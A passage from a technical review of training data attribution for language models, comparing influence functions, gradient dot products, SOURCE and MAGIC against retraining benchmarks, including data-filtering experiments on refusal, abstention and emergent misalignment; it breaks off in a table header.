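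which converges only if every eigenvalue of H is smaller than λ in size. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of 10, all the others are zero, and λ is 0.1. The inverse then gives the steep direction a weight of 1/10.1, or about 0.1, and every other direction a weight of 10. H has the lowest possible rank short of zero, yet the inverse shrinks one direction a hundredfold relative to the rest. The theorem's formula puts the error at 1,000, while the true value is 9.9.

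With millions of parameters, a matrix like this looks almost exactly like a multiple of the identity, because so few directions are steep. Li and colleagues show this visually in a simulation with random matrices. But attribution depends on how much of the gradients lies in the steep directions, and a strong component shared by all the training gradients can lie there.

### Convergence during fine-tuning

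Li and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has reached the minimum that the classical derivation assumes. They measured each method's accuracy at successive checkpoints and found that the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product fluctuated together, while RepSim stayed accurate.

Wei and colleagues' derivation shows that damped influence functions don't strictly need fine-tuning to have fully converged. This matters because developers often stop fine-tuning early on purpose, so a method that needed full convergence would be of little use to them.

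Models trained on the smallest datasets may instead have been trained too much. Li and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs on the harmful mixtures, which had as few as 40 examples. A model that has nearly memorised its training data may have the tiny, noisy gradients that Pruthi and colleagues warned about. One can't tell from the accuracy curves whether a model was trained too little or too much. Adding up scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn and LESS do, would have been a natural remedy to try.

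### Parameter change and behaviour

Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions are defined through changes in parameters, and these don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 whether the data was harmless or harmful, but the success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.7 points with the harmful data.

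However, an influence score depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance, because it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient. Movements of equal length can therefore have very different effects. If the gradient is (1, 0), moving the parameters by (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss by about 0.13, while moving them by (0, 0.13) does not change it to first order.

A better version of the objection is that the loss on one completion can change without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9, and removing some training examples lowers this to 0.8. The loss on the refusal roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22, but a model that always gives its most probable answer still refuses every time. Even if influence scores predicted the change in loss perfectly, removing the examples they identify might not stop the refusals. To find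 out how often this happens, researchers have to change the training data, retrain the model and measure its behaviour.

### Earlier findings of fragility

Researchers doubted whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining before the scores were used on large language models. The best-known evidence comes from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which measured the effect of removing a training example by continuing to train the model without it. For a small network that classified iris flowers, where the exact Hessian could be computed, the rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

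Larger image classifiers generally did worse. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the correlation was 0.87 with a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50. The pattern was not uniform, though. On CIFAR-10, several networks gave better scores without weight decay than with it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the measurements were unreliable. Two more epochs on the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, so the effect of leaving out a single image could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead, the approach used by the linear datamodeling score.

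Later researchers questioned whether these tests had used the right comparison. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* interprets damping in terms of further training, which implies that the scores need not match leave-one-out retraining. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to models that satisfy the convexity assumption and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the scores.

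More recent retraining tests also count against the general claim that influence scores fail. In Li, Le and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, EK-FAC and LoRIF scores correlated only modestly with retraining results, but the correlations were well above zero.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

The newest sceptical evidence comes from an intervention experiment that Rosser and Lee described in a July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with rank-64 adapters on about 25,000 examples, then chose seven behaviours that had appeared or grown stronger, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a classifier on the model's internal activations (a probe) and a language model that read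 and rated each example (a judge). They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model produce such phrases less often.

The probe and the judge failed too, so the problem isn't specific to influence functions. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours. If Rosser and Lee are right, there is no small set of responsible examples for even a perfect ranking to find.

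A separate test is harder for defenders of influence functions to explain away. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose half the data to remove, then measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers.

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
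|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Activation similarity compares how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations on a training example and on the queries. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than this method did, but left twice as much misalignment. EK-FAC was clearly better than chance at finding relevant examples, but removing them changed behaviour only slightly more than random removal did. Rosser and Lee give no error margins, so that small difference could be noise. The gap between EK-FAC and the probe looks too large to be noise. Here the cause was known and removable, and EK-FAC is one of the better curvature approximations, so crude estimation is a much less plausible explanation than it is for Li and colleagues'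 results.

### Rewriting the responses instead

Influence functions describe the effect of removing or reweighting a training example, but a developer can also rewrite the example's response. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these options for abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples and used EK-FAC to score each example's influence on 300 target abstentions. They took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples and, for each group separately, deleted the examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

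Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Luo and colleagues found that the selected examples had no reliable advantage over random ones, and changing the weights or the number of examples produced no consistent pattern.

In a further test on safety refusals, deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal gave better results than deleting random ones on all five benchmarks of harmful requests. But doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal gave worse results than doubling the weight of random ones on four of the five.

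Rewriting the responses had much clearer effects. Luo and colleagues kept each instruction and replaced its response with one of 80 general statements that the model could not answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the retrained models abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
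| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with statements of willingness to comply had the opposite effect, and again the effect was larger for the selected examples than for random ones. As abstention increased, the models also declined more questions they could have answered. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the lowest-scoring examples, the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%.

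Deleting an example only removes its gradient, while rewriting it also adds a new gradient that pushes the model directly towards abstention. This explains why rewriting has a stronger effect, but not why the choice of examples matters. Luo and colleagues found that both ends of the ranking contained many prompts related to unanswerable questions, including some whose original responses answered anyway. Rewriting such a response teaches the model to abstain on a prompt similar to the test prompts.

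This suggests that the scores were useful mainly for finding relevant prompts. The sign of a score distinguishes helpful examples from harmful ones, but on OLMo2-1B, ranking examples by the size of their scores alone worked about as well as the signed ranking. The ranking computed on OLMo2-1B also generally beat random selection on the other three models, so much of the useful information seems to be about the data rather than one particular model.

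Even so, these prompts were not easy to find. In the comparison on OLMo2-1B, the examples EK-FAC selected had larger lasting effects than those selected by TRAK, gradient dot products or cosine similarity. Luo and colleagues also selected examples using a probe that detects unanswerable questions in the model's representations. The probe worked about as well as EK-FAC when they rewrote responses to discourage abstention, but much worse when they rewrote them to encourage it, probably because many of the examples it selected already had responses that abstained. Excluding such examples before selection would test more fairly whether a developer who plans to rewrite data needs influence scores.

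## Which change to training should a score predict?

The sceptical results above came from different tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared scores with class labels, Basu and colleagues compared them with the effect of continuing to train the finished model, and Rosser and Lee compared them with the effect of retraining without thousands of examples at once. A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so part of the disagreement about curvature is about which change to training a score should predict.

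### Retraining from the starting checkpoint

A developer who plans to delete a training example wants to know how a new fine-tuning run would turn out without it. With LoRA, the new run starts from the same pre-trained weights, with fresh adapters. Influence functions estimate how the finished model's parameters would shift if the example counted somewhat less in the training loss. That is closer to a warm start, in which training continues from the finished model without the example. If the loss is strictly convex, the new run and the warm start end at the same minimum. A network's loss has many minima, so the two runs can end at different ones.

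Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and two training examples with losses ½(θ₁ − 1)² and ½(θ₂ − 1)². Training moves both parameters to 1. Retraining from the start without the second example leaves θ₂ at 0. A warm start, which continues from the trained parameters without that example, leaves θ₂ at 1 because the first example's loss doesn't depend on θ₂. The second example's influence score is zero because its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so the score correctly predicts the result of the warm start but not of retraining.

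Real networks show a similar mismatch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The rank correlation between influence scores and the effect of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. Wei and colleagues also found almost no correlation on two small regression datasets, for both first-order and second-order scores. All these networks started from random weights. A LoRA run starts from a pre-trained model and usually changes the weights less, so cold and warm starts may end closer together.

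### The proximal Bregman response function

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* splits the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods measure different quantities: influence functions assume that retraining starts from the trained parameters, damping holds the parameters near those values, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The other two are errors from treating the model's response as linear and from approximately inverting the curvature matrix. The first three parts dominated on every task with a neural network, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller.

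The paper therefore proposes a target that builds in the first three, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the finished parameters, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − ε·ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where ε = 1/n corresponds to removing the example z. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which compares the model's outputs yᵢ on training example i with its outputs yᵢˢ before the change:

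Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(yᵢ) − ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yᵢˢ)·(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)

For the usual language-model loss, the actual label cancels out of Dᵢ, so Dᵢ measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved. The first term therefore penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to θˢ. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first and third terms as penalising distance in function space and weight space.

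Influence functions fit this target well because Dᵢ and its slope are both zero at θˢ. This makes θˢ a minimum when ε is zero, however early training stopped. The zero slope also removes the network's second derivatives from the curvature, leaving exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The classical derivation then gives the damped influence score, q·(G + λI)⁻¹g. *Steering by Influence* points out that this score is the exact influence for the PBRF, so using the damped Gauss-Newton matrix is no longer an approximation.

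The MNIST experiment compared influence scores with all three targets. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removed examples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. All five PBRF correlations do, while the warm-start correlations follow no consistent pattern. For the same paper's two-layer transformer, trained on text for ten epochs, stopping before convergence accounted for the largest part of the gap.

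Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective, chosen specifically to be close to influence functions. Nobody trains a model this way, so agreement with the PBRF shows only that an influence score is accurate for its own target. A developer who wants to delete data needs further evidence that the score predicts the effect of deleting it. However, the PBRF separates the effect of removing an example from the effect of training for longer, whereas a warm start from a half-trained model mixes the two.

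### Further training from the final model

Wei and colleagues separate these effects in a different way. They keep the ordinary training loss, continue training the finished model with and without the example, and take the difference. Their target is

E[ℓ(z′; θ₋ᵢ) − ℓ(z′; θ₊)]

where θ₊ and θ₋ᵢ are the parameters after further training with and without example i, and E is the average over random data orders. By their derivation, a gradient dot product should suit a short continuation, and an influence function a longer one.

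Wei and colleagues tested this on six datasets. They trained small networks on four tabular datasets and the image classifier ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned all the weights of BERT on SST-2, a sentiment dataset. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each of the other two. For each example left out, they continued training with 100 random data orders, at a tenth of the original learning rate. For most datasets, they measured the loss on 100 test examples. BERT took 5,000 runs of about 12 minutes each, or 1,000 GPU-hours, although each run lasted only one epoch.

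Wei and colleagues subtracted 1/n of a removed example's loss from every batch, because its removal would otherwise affect only the batch that contained it. They also subtracted the average effect across all left-out examples. The more obvious choice, subtracting the result of training on the full dataset, left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch and made some results very noisy. They then computed the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the measured effects as further training went on.

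Gradient dot products started among the highest of all the methods and then declined. Grad-Cos generally did worse, and DataInf behaved like a first-order method. Influence scores from LiSSA and conjugate gradients held steady or improved as training continued, but never reached the peak of the first-order methods. On the income dataset Folktables, conjugate gradients eventually overtook the first-order methods as they declined. EK-FAC was at least as good as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and worse on the other three datasets. TRAK did poorly throughout, probably in part because it used only one model.

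Some of these curves changed when Wei and colleagues continued training with Adam instead of stochastic gradient descent. The influence scores on the two regression datasets also peaked and then declined, and the first-order scores for Folktables peaked after a few epochs instead of at the start.

All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero, and the same two of the 50 training texts were the most influential for almost every query, so the cosine depends mostly on how a method scores those two texts. A random sample of 50 is also unlikely to include the training examples that matter most for a particular query. The result is a reason for caution about using these methods on text models, but it is a weak test of whether a method can find the top few examples in a full dataset.

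The measured effects also show that label errors can be only loosely related to influence. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the left-out examples and tried to identify the flipped labels from the effects of one epoch of further training. The AUC was 0.995 on SST-2, 0.76 on the credit dataset FICO and only 0.63 on Folktables.

### Following training in segments

Unrolled differentiation measures what an example contributed to the original run by following its effect step by step, which further training starts too late to do. When a batch of b examples includes the example, its contribution to that step's parameter change is −ηg/b, where η is the learning rate and g is the example's gradient. Each later step multiplies this displacement by I − ηH, where H is the curvature on that step's batch. TracIn omits these multiplications. Including them requires the parameters from every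 step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. Take a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, and a direction with average curvature h. The segment multiplies the example's average gradient in that direction by

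(1 − e^(−ηKh))/h

Each later segment then multiplies the result by e^(−ηKh), using its own η, K and h. The score is the dot product of the query's gradient with the total over all segments. The table shows these factors for ηK = 10, next to the weight from an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1.

| Curvature h | Weight from one segment | Damped influence weight | Share left after another segment |
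|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 90% |

The two weights are similar, so a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. A single segment can't represent how later training erases an early example's effect in steep directions but mostly preserves it in flat ones (last column).

SOURCE needs saved checkpoints and the learning rates, but not the order of the data, because it estimates the average effect of using an example at any point in a segment. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much.

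SOURCE was tested on models ranging from a small digit classifier to GPT-2, using 100 random subsets of the training data to compute each linear datamodeling score (LDS). With one training run per method, it consistently beat TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. When scores were averaged over ten models for each method, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

In another test, Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on two datasets with partly corrupted targets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn here, although they had done better on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE beat both. Since SOURCE and the influence functions used the same type of curvature approximation, the result suggests that following the training run can matter as much as improving the inverse. None of these tests used LoRA, but short LoRA runs resemble the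 three-epoch setting more than the converged one.

### Differentiating through every step

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each example's weight, along the run that actually took place, without a segment approximation. It works backwards from the final model, starting with v = q. At each step it adds (η/b)·v·g to the score of every example in the batch, then replaces v with (I − ηH)v. For an optimiser such as Adam, the derivative of that optimiser's update replaces I − ηH. One backward pass scores all the training examples for one query.

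This requires the exact batches and the optimiser's state at every step, which can be stored or recovered by rerunning parts of training. LoRA greatly reduces the storage needed. In the earlier example with 8.4 million adapter parameters, the parameters and Adam's two running averages take up 101 megabytes per step at four bytes per number, or 101 gigabytes for 1,000 steps. For all 7 billion parameters, the same 1,000 steps would take up 84 terabytes.

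Even an exact derivative with respect to an example's weight can mispredict the effect of removing that example. In the two-parameter example, 10 steps of gradient descent on the summed losses with a learning rate of 0.1 bring θ₂ to 0.65. Without the second training example, θ₂ would be 0, but the derivative predicts a change of only 0.39. After 100 steps, the true effect of removal is 1.00 and the derivative is 0.0003. The derivative is so small because, after that many steps, training with a slightly lower weight would give almost the same θ₂, even though removing the example would leave it at 0.

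*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. On the smaller model, values in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step and overflowed, leaving 45% of the scores without a finite value after 30,518 steps. At 0.45% per step, a number grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over that many steps, while the largest standard 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸. Limiting the size of v prevented the overflow, but the predictions were still poor. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which is close to chance with only 12 subsets each.

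MAGIC did far better over short stretches of training. On the larger model, Lee and colleagues attributed four 100-step windows and retrained on 48 subsets for each. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in every window and at least 0.99 in three. A plain dot product at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same retrained models. But it ignores both later steps and how the optimiser scales its updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of MAGIC's advantage came from tracking later steps.

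It is unclear how long a fine-tuning run can be before the scores fail. With 5,900 examples and a batch size of 32, an epoch takes 185 steps. Three epochs take 555 steps, which is longer than the windows that worked but shorter than the full runs that failed. On the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so the length may not have been the cause. Before relying on the scores for a LoRA run, a developer could check them by retraining on a few dozen subsets.

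### One run or the average of many

MAGIC estimates the effect on one particular training run, while SOURCE and further training are meant to estimate the average effect over possible runs. Averaging makes sense because the order of the data is arbitrary, and a developer who retrains will usually get a different one. Averaging is also necessary for measuring small effects. Suppose removing an example changes the query's loss by 0.001, and reshuffling the data changes it by 0.01 on average. If the runs with and without the example are independent, it takes about 800 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. Using the same data order for both runs in a pair can reduce the number of pairs needed.

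Wei and colleagues found that, on all six datasets, gradient-based scores matched the results of further training better when those results were averaged over more seeds. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. They also discuss a 2023 paper by Nguyen, Seo and Oh that recommends reporting the spread of an example's scores across runs instead of a single number.

The variation between runs can be large enough to change which examples matter. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the rank correlation between runs was never above 0.09. MAGIC predicted retraining accurately within a run, so inaccurate scores are unlikely to explain the low correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.09, each average would have to include scores from about 40 runs for two independent averages to have a correlation of 0.8.

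Someone investigating why a deployed model gave a particular answer may still want the scores from that model's own training run. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next training set needs scores averaged over several runs, or scores for groups of examples. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the individual blocks with extreme scores changed from run to run, but the most common types of data among them stayed the same.

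### Removing groups of examples

Pruthi and colleagues used duplicate examples to criticise leave-one-out scores. Duplicates also show why adding up individual scores can give a badly wrong estimate of a group's effect. If the two-parameter model were trained on two copies of its second example, retraining without one copy would still take θ₂ to 1, but retraining without both would leave it at 0.

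Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct part of this error. They estimate the rise in the query's loss after removing a group S as

(1/n)·q·u + (1/2n²)·u·H_q u

where u is the sum of H⁻¹g over the group and H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains an interaction for every pair of examples, which is usually positive when the two push the model in similar directions. For example, take ten identical examples that each contribute 0.01 to the first term and, alone, 0.001 to the second. Removing one raises the loss by 0.011, and ten times that is 0.11. For the whole group, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the prediction is 0.2.

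Heo and colleagues compared the formula with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups of similar examples to make the test hard. The formula had the highest rank correlation in all six, up to 0.67 higher than that of the plain sum. They also used it to choose 5% of the LESS pool for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. When the formula is used to add data, its first term changes sign but its second does not, so the method avoids examples that duplicate those already chosen. The table shows the average over seven tasks and the results for two sets of maths problems.

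| Selection method | Seven-task average | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 | 24.7 |
| Influence without interactions | 57.3 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 41.8 | 8.8 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 | 30.9 |

The two influence methods differ only in the interaction term, so this is good evidence that redundancy was hurting the selection. LESS falls below random selection only because of AQuA. Without that task, it would be slightly ahead, at 69.9 to 69.4.

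The correction is limited because it still adds up the parameter changes of the individual examples, so it also gives zero for the two copies in the two-parameter model, whose gradients are both zero. Lee and colleagues found a less artificial case in which adding up the scores would have been badly misleading. The scores of worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero, with many strongly helpful blocks and about as many strongly harmful ones. But when they removed the worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. The scores covered only 100 steps, so they were not a direct prediction of this result.

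The linear datamodeling score (LDS) rarely detects such errors because it tests predictions on random subsets of the training data. If ten similar examples support a behaviour, a random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in a thousand draws. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still fail to predict what happens when a developer removes the whole group.

### Tracing an output to pretraining data

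A fine-tuned model's answer may also depend on examples outside the fine-tuning set. Rosser and Lee suspected that their model had already learned most of the behaviours they studied when fine-tuning began. Multi-stage influence traces a pretraining example's effect through the fine-tuning that followed. Applying an ordinary influence function to both datasets at once assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, but fine-tuning often makes a model worse on its pretraining data.

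SOURCE handles this by treating pretraining and fine-tuning as separate segments. In a direction with curvature h, fine-tuning multiplies the example's effect at the end of pretraining by e^(−ηKh), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of fine-tuning steps. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, ηK is 0.01. About 99% of the effect would then remain where the curvature is 1, but almost none would remain where it is 1,600, the largest curvature that Klochkov and Liu found for Llama-1. Bae and colleagues tested the two-stage version on image classifiers trained on one set of domains, such as digits at several angles, and then on another. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage data better than TRAK did, and better than influence functions on the combined data.

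LoRA changes the calculation because fine-tuning leaves the pre-trained weights W0 where they were. A pretraining example can affect the answer directly through W0, or indirectly by changing which adapters fine-tuning learns. If fine-tuning reaches a minimum, the chain rule gives the score

(q_W − C·H_φ⁻¹q_φ)·H_P⁻¹g

Here q_W and q_φ are the query's gradients with respect to W0 and the adapters, and H_φ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the adapters. C contains the mixed second derivatives of that loss with respect to W0 and the adapters, H_P is the curvature of the pretraining loss, and g is the pretraining example's gradient. Since g and H_P cover all the pretrained weights, LoRA's savings in storage and computation largely disappear.

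Dropping the term with C would simplify the calculation but ignore the indirect effect, which can be large. Lee and colleagues pre-trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pre-trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC predicted the effect of removing arithmetic data almost perfectly in both models (LDS above 0.99), but scores for the arithmetic examples alone did not measure how much the earlier data had contributed. The arithmetic training updated all the weights, so the indirect effect may be smaller with LoRA.

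## Does curvature improve attribution in direct comparisons?

A score's accuracy depends on which change to training it is meant to predict, so the fairest test of curvature computes gradient dot products and influence scores for the same model and checks both against the same retrained copies. Few studies of language models do this. The two newest attribution libraries come with benchmarks based on retraining, which compare curvature methods with each other and with methods that follow the training run, but neither includes a plain gradient dot product. The comparisons that do include dot products use smaller models or a reference other than retraining.

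### GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and attributed its loss on 50 test passages to the training data. They compared the attribution scores with results from 400 retrained models. The table gives each method's linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is based on rank order, with a 95% confidence interval. It also gives the Pearson correlation, which takes the size of differences into account.

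| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the order is reliable for this model. But EK-FAC's lead over TrackStar doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because TrackStar also compresses the gradients and scales them to length one. SOURCE's lead over EK-FAC is easier to interpret. Both use an approximate Hessian, but SOURCE computes it at several checkpoints and follows each example's effect between them, which seems to have helped here. The nearest evidence for a dot product on GPT-2 is still the earlier test by Li, Le and colleagues, in which compressed dot products had an LDS of 0.058 and EK-FAC had 0.394.

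MAGIC's near-perfect score probably comes partly from how the reference models were retrained. Quirke and colleagues' trainer can remove an example by setting the weight of its loss to zero, which leaves the batches and their order unchanged. If the reference models were retrained this way, they repeat the exact run that MAGIC differentiated, whereas EK-FAC uses no information about the order. MAGIC's lead would probably shrink if a developer's next run shuffled the data differently.

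Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a LoRA model. They took a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data contained little hazardous biology and fine-tuned it with rank-32 adapters on 130 million tokens, mostly from a corpus built for research on unlearning hazardous knowledge. They then scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. With 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, one pass over this data takes about 990 steps. Lee and colleagues found MAGIC accurate in much shorter windows of 100 steps, so this result suggests that the method may also work over an ordinary LoRA run. But removing a tenth of the data is an easier test than predicting the effect of single examples, and the experiment did not compare MAGIC with any other attribution method.

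### How retraining noise lowers the scores

A low LDS can come from random differences between the reference training runs instead of the attribution method, because no method can predict those differences from the subset alone. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) works out how much this randomness lowers the score.

They treat the output of a retrained model as F(S), the average output over all possible runs on subset S, plus noise with mean zero. Let ν be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of F(S) across subsets. If an experimenter averages R runs per subset, then

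measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R)

A perfect method has a true correlation of 1, so the highest correlation we can expect from it is 1/√(1 + ν/R). Vary and colleagues estimated ν from 8,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two language models and 12,000 training runs for an image classifier. The first column of numbers shows their median estimate of ν over queries, and the other two follow from the formula.

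| Model and data | ν | Best possible with one run per subset | With five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The fine-tuned models are much less noisy than the image classifier, probably in part because every run starts from the same pre-trained weights. LoRA adds some randomness because each run draws a new starting value for A, but none of these three tests measures the effect of this randomness.

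Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise. Suppose the variance between runs on the same subset averages 0.02, and the averages of two runs have a variance of 0.06 across subsets. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 0.01, so the variance of F(S) is 0.05 and ν is 0.4, close to the value for GPT-2. A measured correlation of 0.40 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.40 × √(0.06/0.05) = 0.44. This approach reproduced the score from five runs per subset with two to five times fewer retrained models.

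Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 after averaging its scores over ten models and the reference over five runs. Removing the remaining noise raises the LDS only to about 0.48, so most of the gap between EK-FAC and a perfect score comes from EK-FAC itself, or from a mismatch between what it estimates and what retraining measures.

Noise in the retrained models lowers every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't favour either dot products or curvature, but it does make small differences between them harder to see. A true gain of 0.05 from curvature would appear as about 0.04 on GPT-2 with one run per subset, and as about 0.02 on the image classifier.

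Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero. For an LDS of 0.46 and roughly normal data, Vary and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about −0.03 with 12 subsets but only −0.001 with 400. Their correction for this bias matters most for someone who can retrain only a few dozen models.

Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients. Averaging over ten models may explain part of the difference between the 0.464 that Vary and colleagues reported for EK-FAC and the 0.257 that Quirke and colleagues measured. The two tests also used different batch sizes and references. LDS values from different studies therefore can't be compared to decide whether curvature helps, even when the model and text are nominally the same.

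### A 16-step run replayed without one sequence

Liu and colleagues avoid retraining noise by making training deterministic. They fine-tune all the parameters of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B for one epoch on 512 WikiText-2 sequences of 128 tokens, in 16 steps of 32 sequences each. They then replay the run 50 times, each time leaving a different sequence out of its batch, and record how the loss changes on each of 64 held-out sequences. This reference is called trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO). For each held-out sequence, they compute the rank correlation between the 50 attribution scores and the 50 changes in loss.

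The table shows the average correlations, with the time and GPU memory needed to attribute all 64 queries on OLMo-3-7B. AdamW-influence, from a 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues, computes the Adam update that each example would cause and follows its effect through the remaining steps. Its reduced version uses ten random sets of 8,192 gradient entries per layer. A dash means the method exceeded the limits of one B200 GPU and a terabyte of disk.

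| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B | Seconds | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
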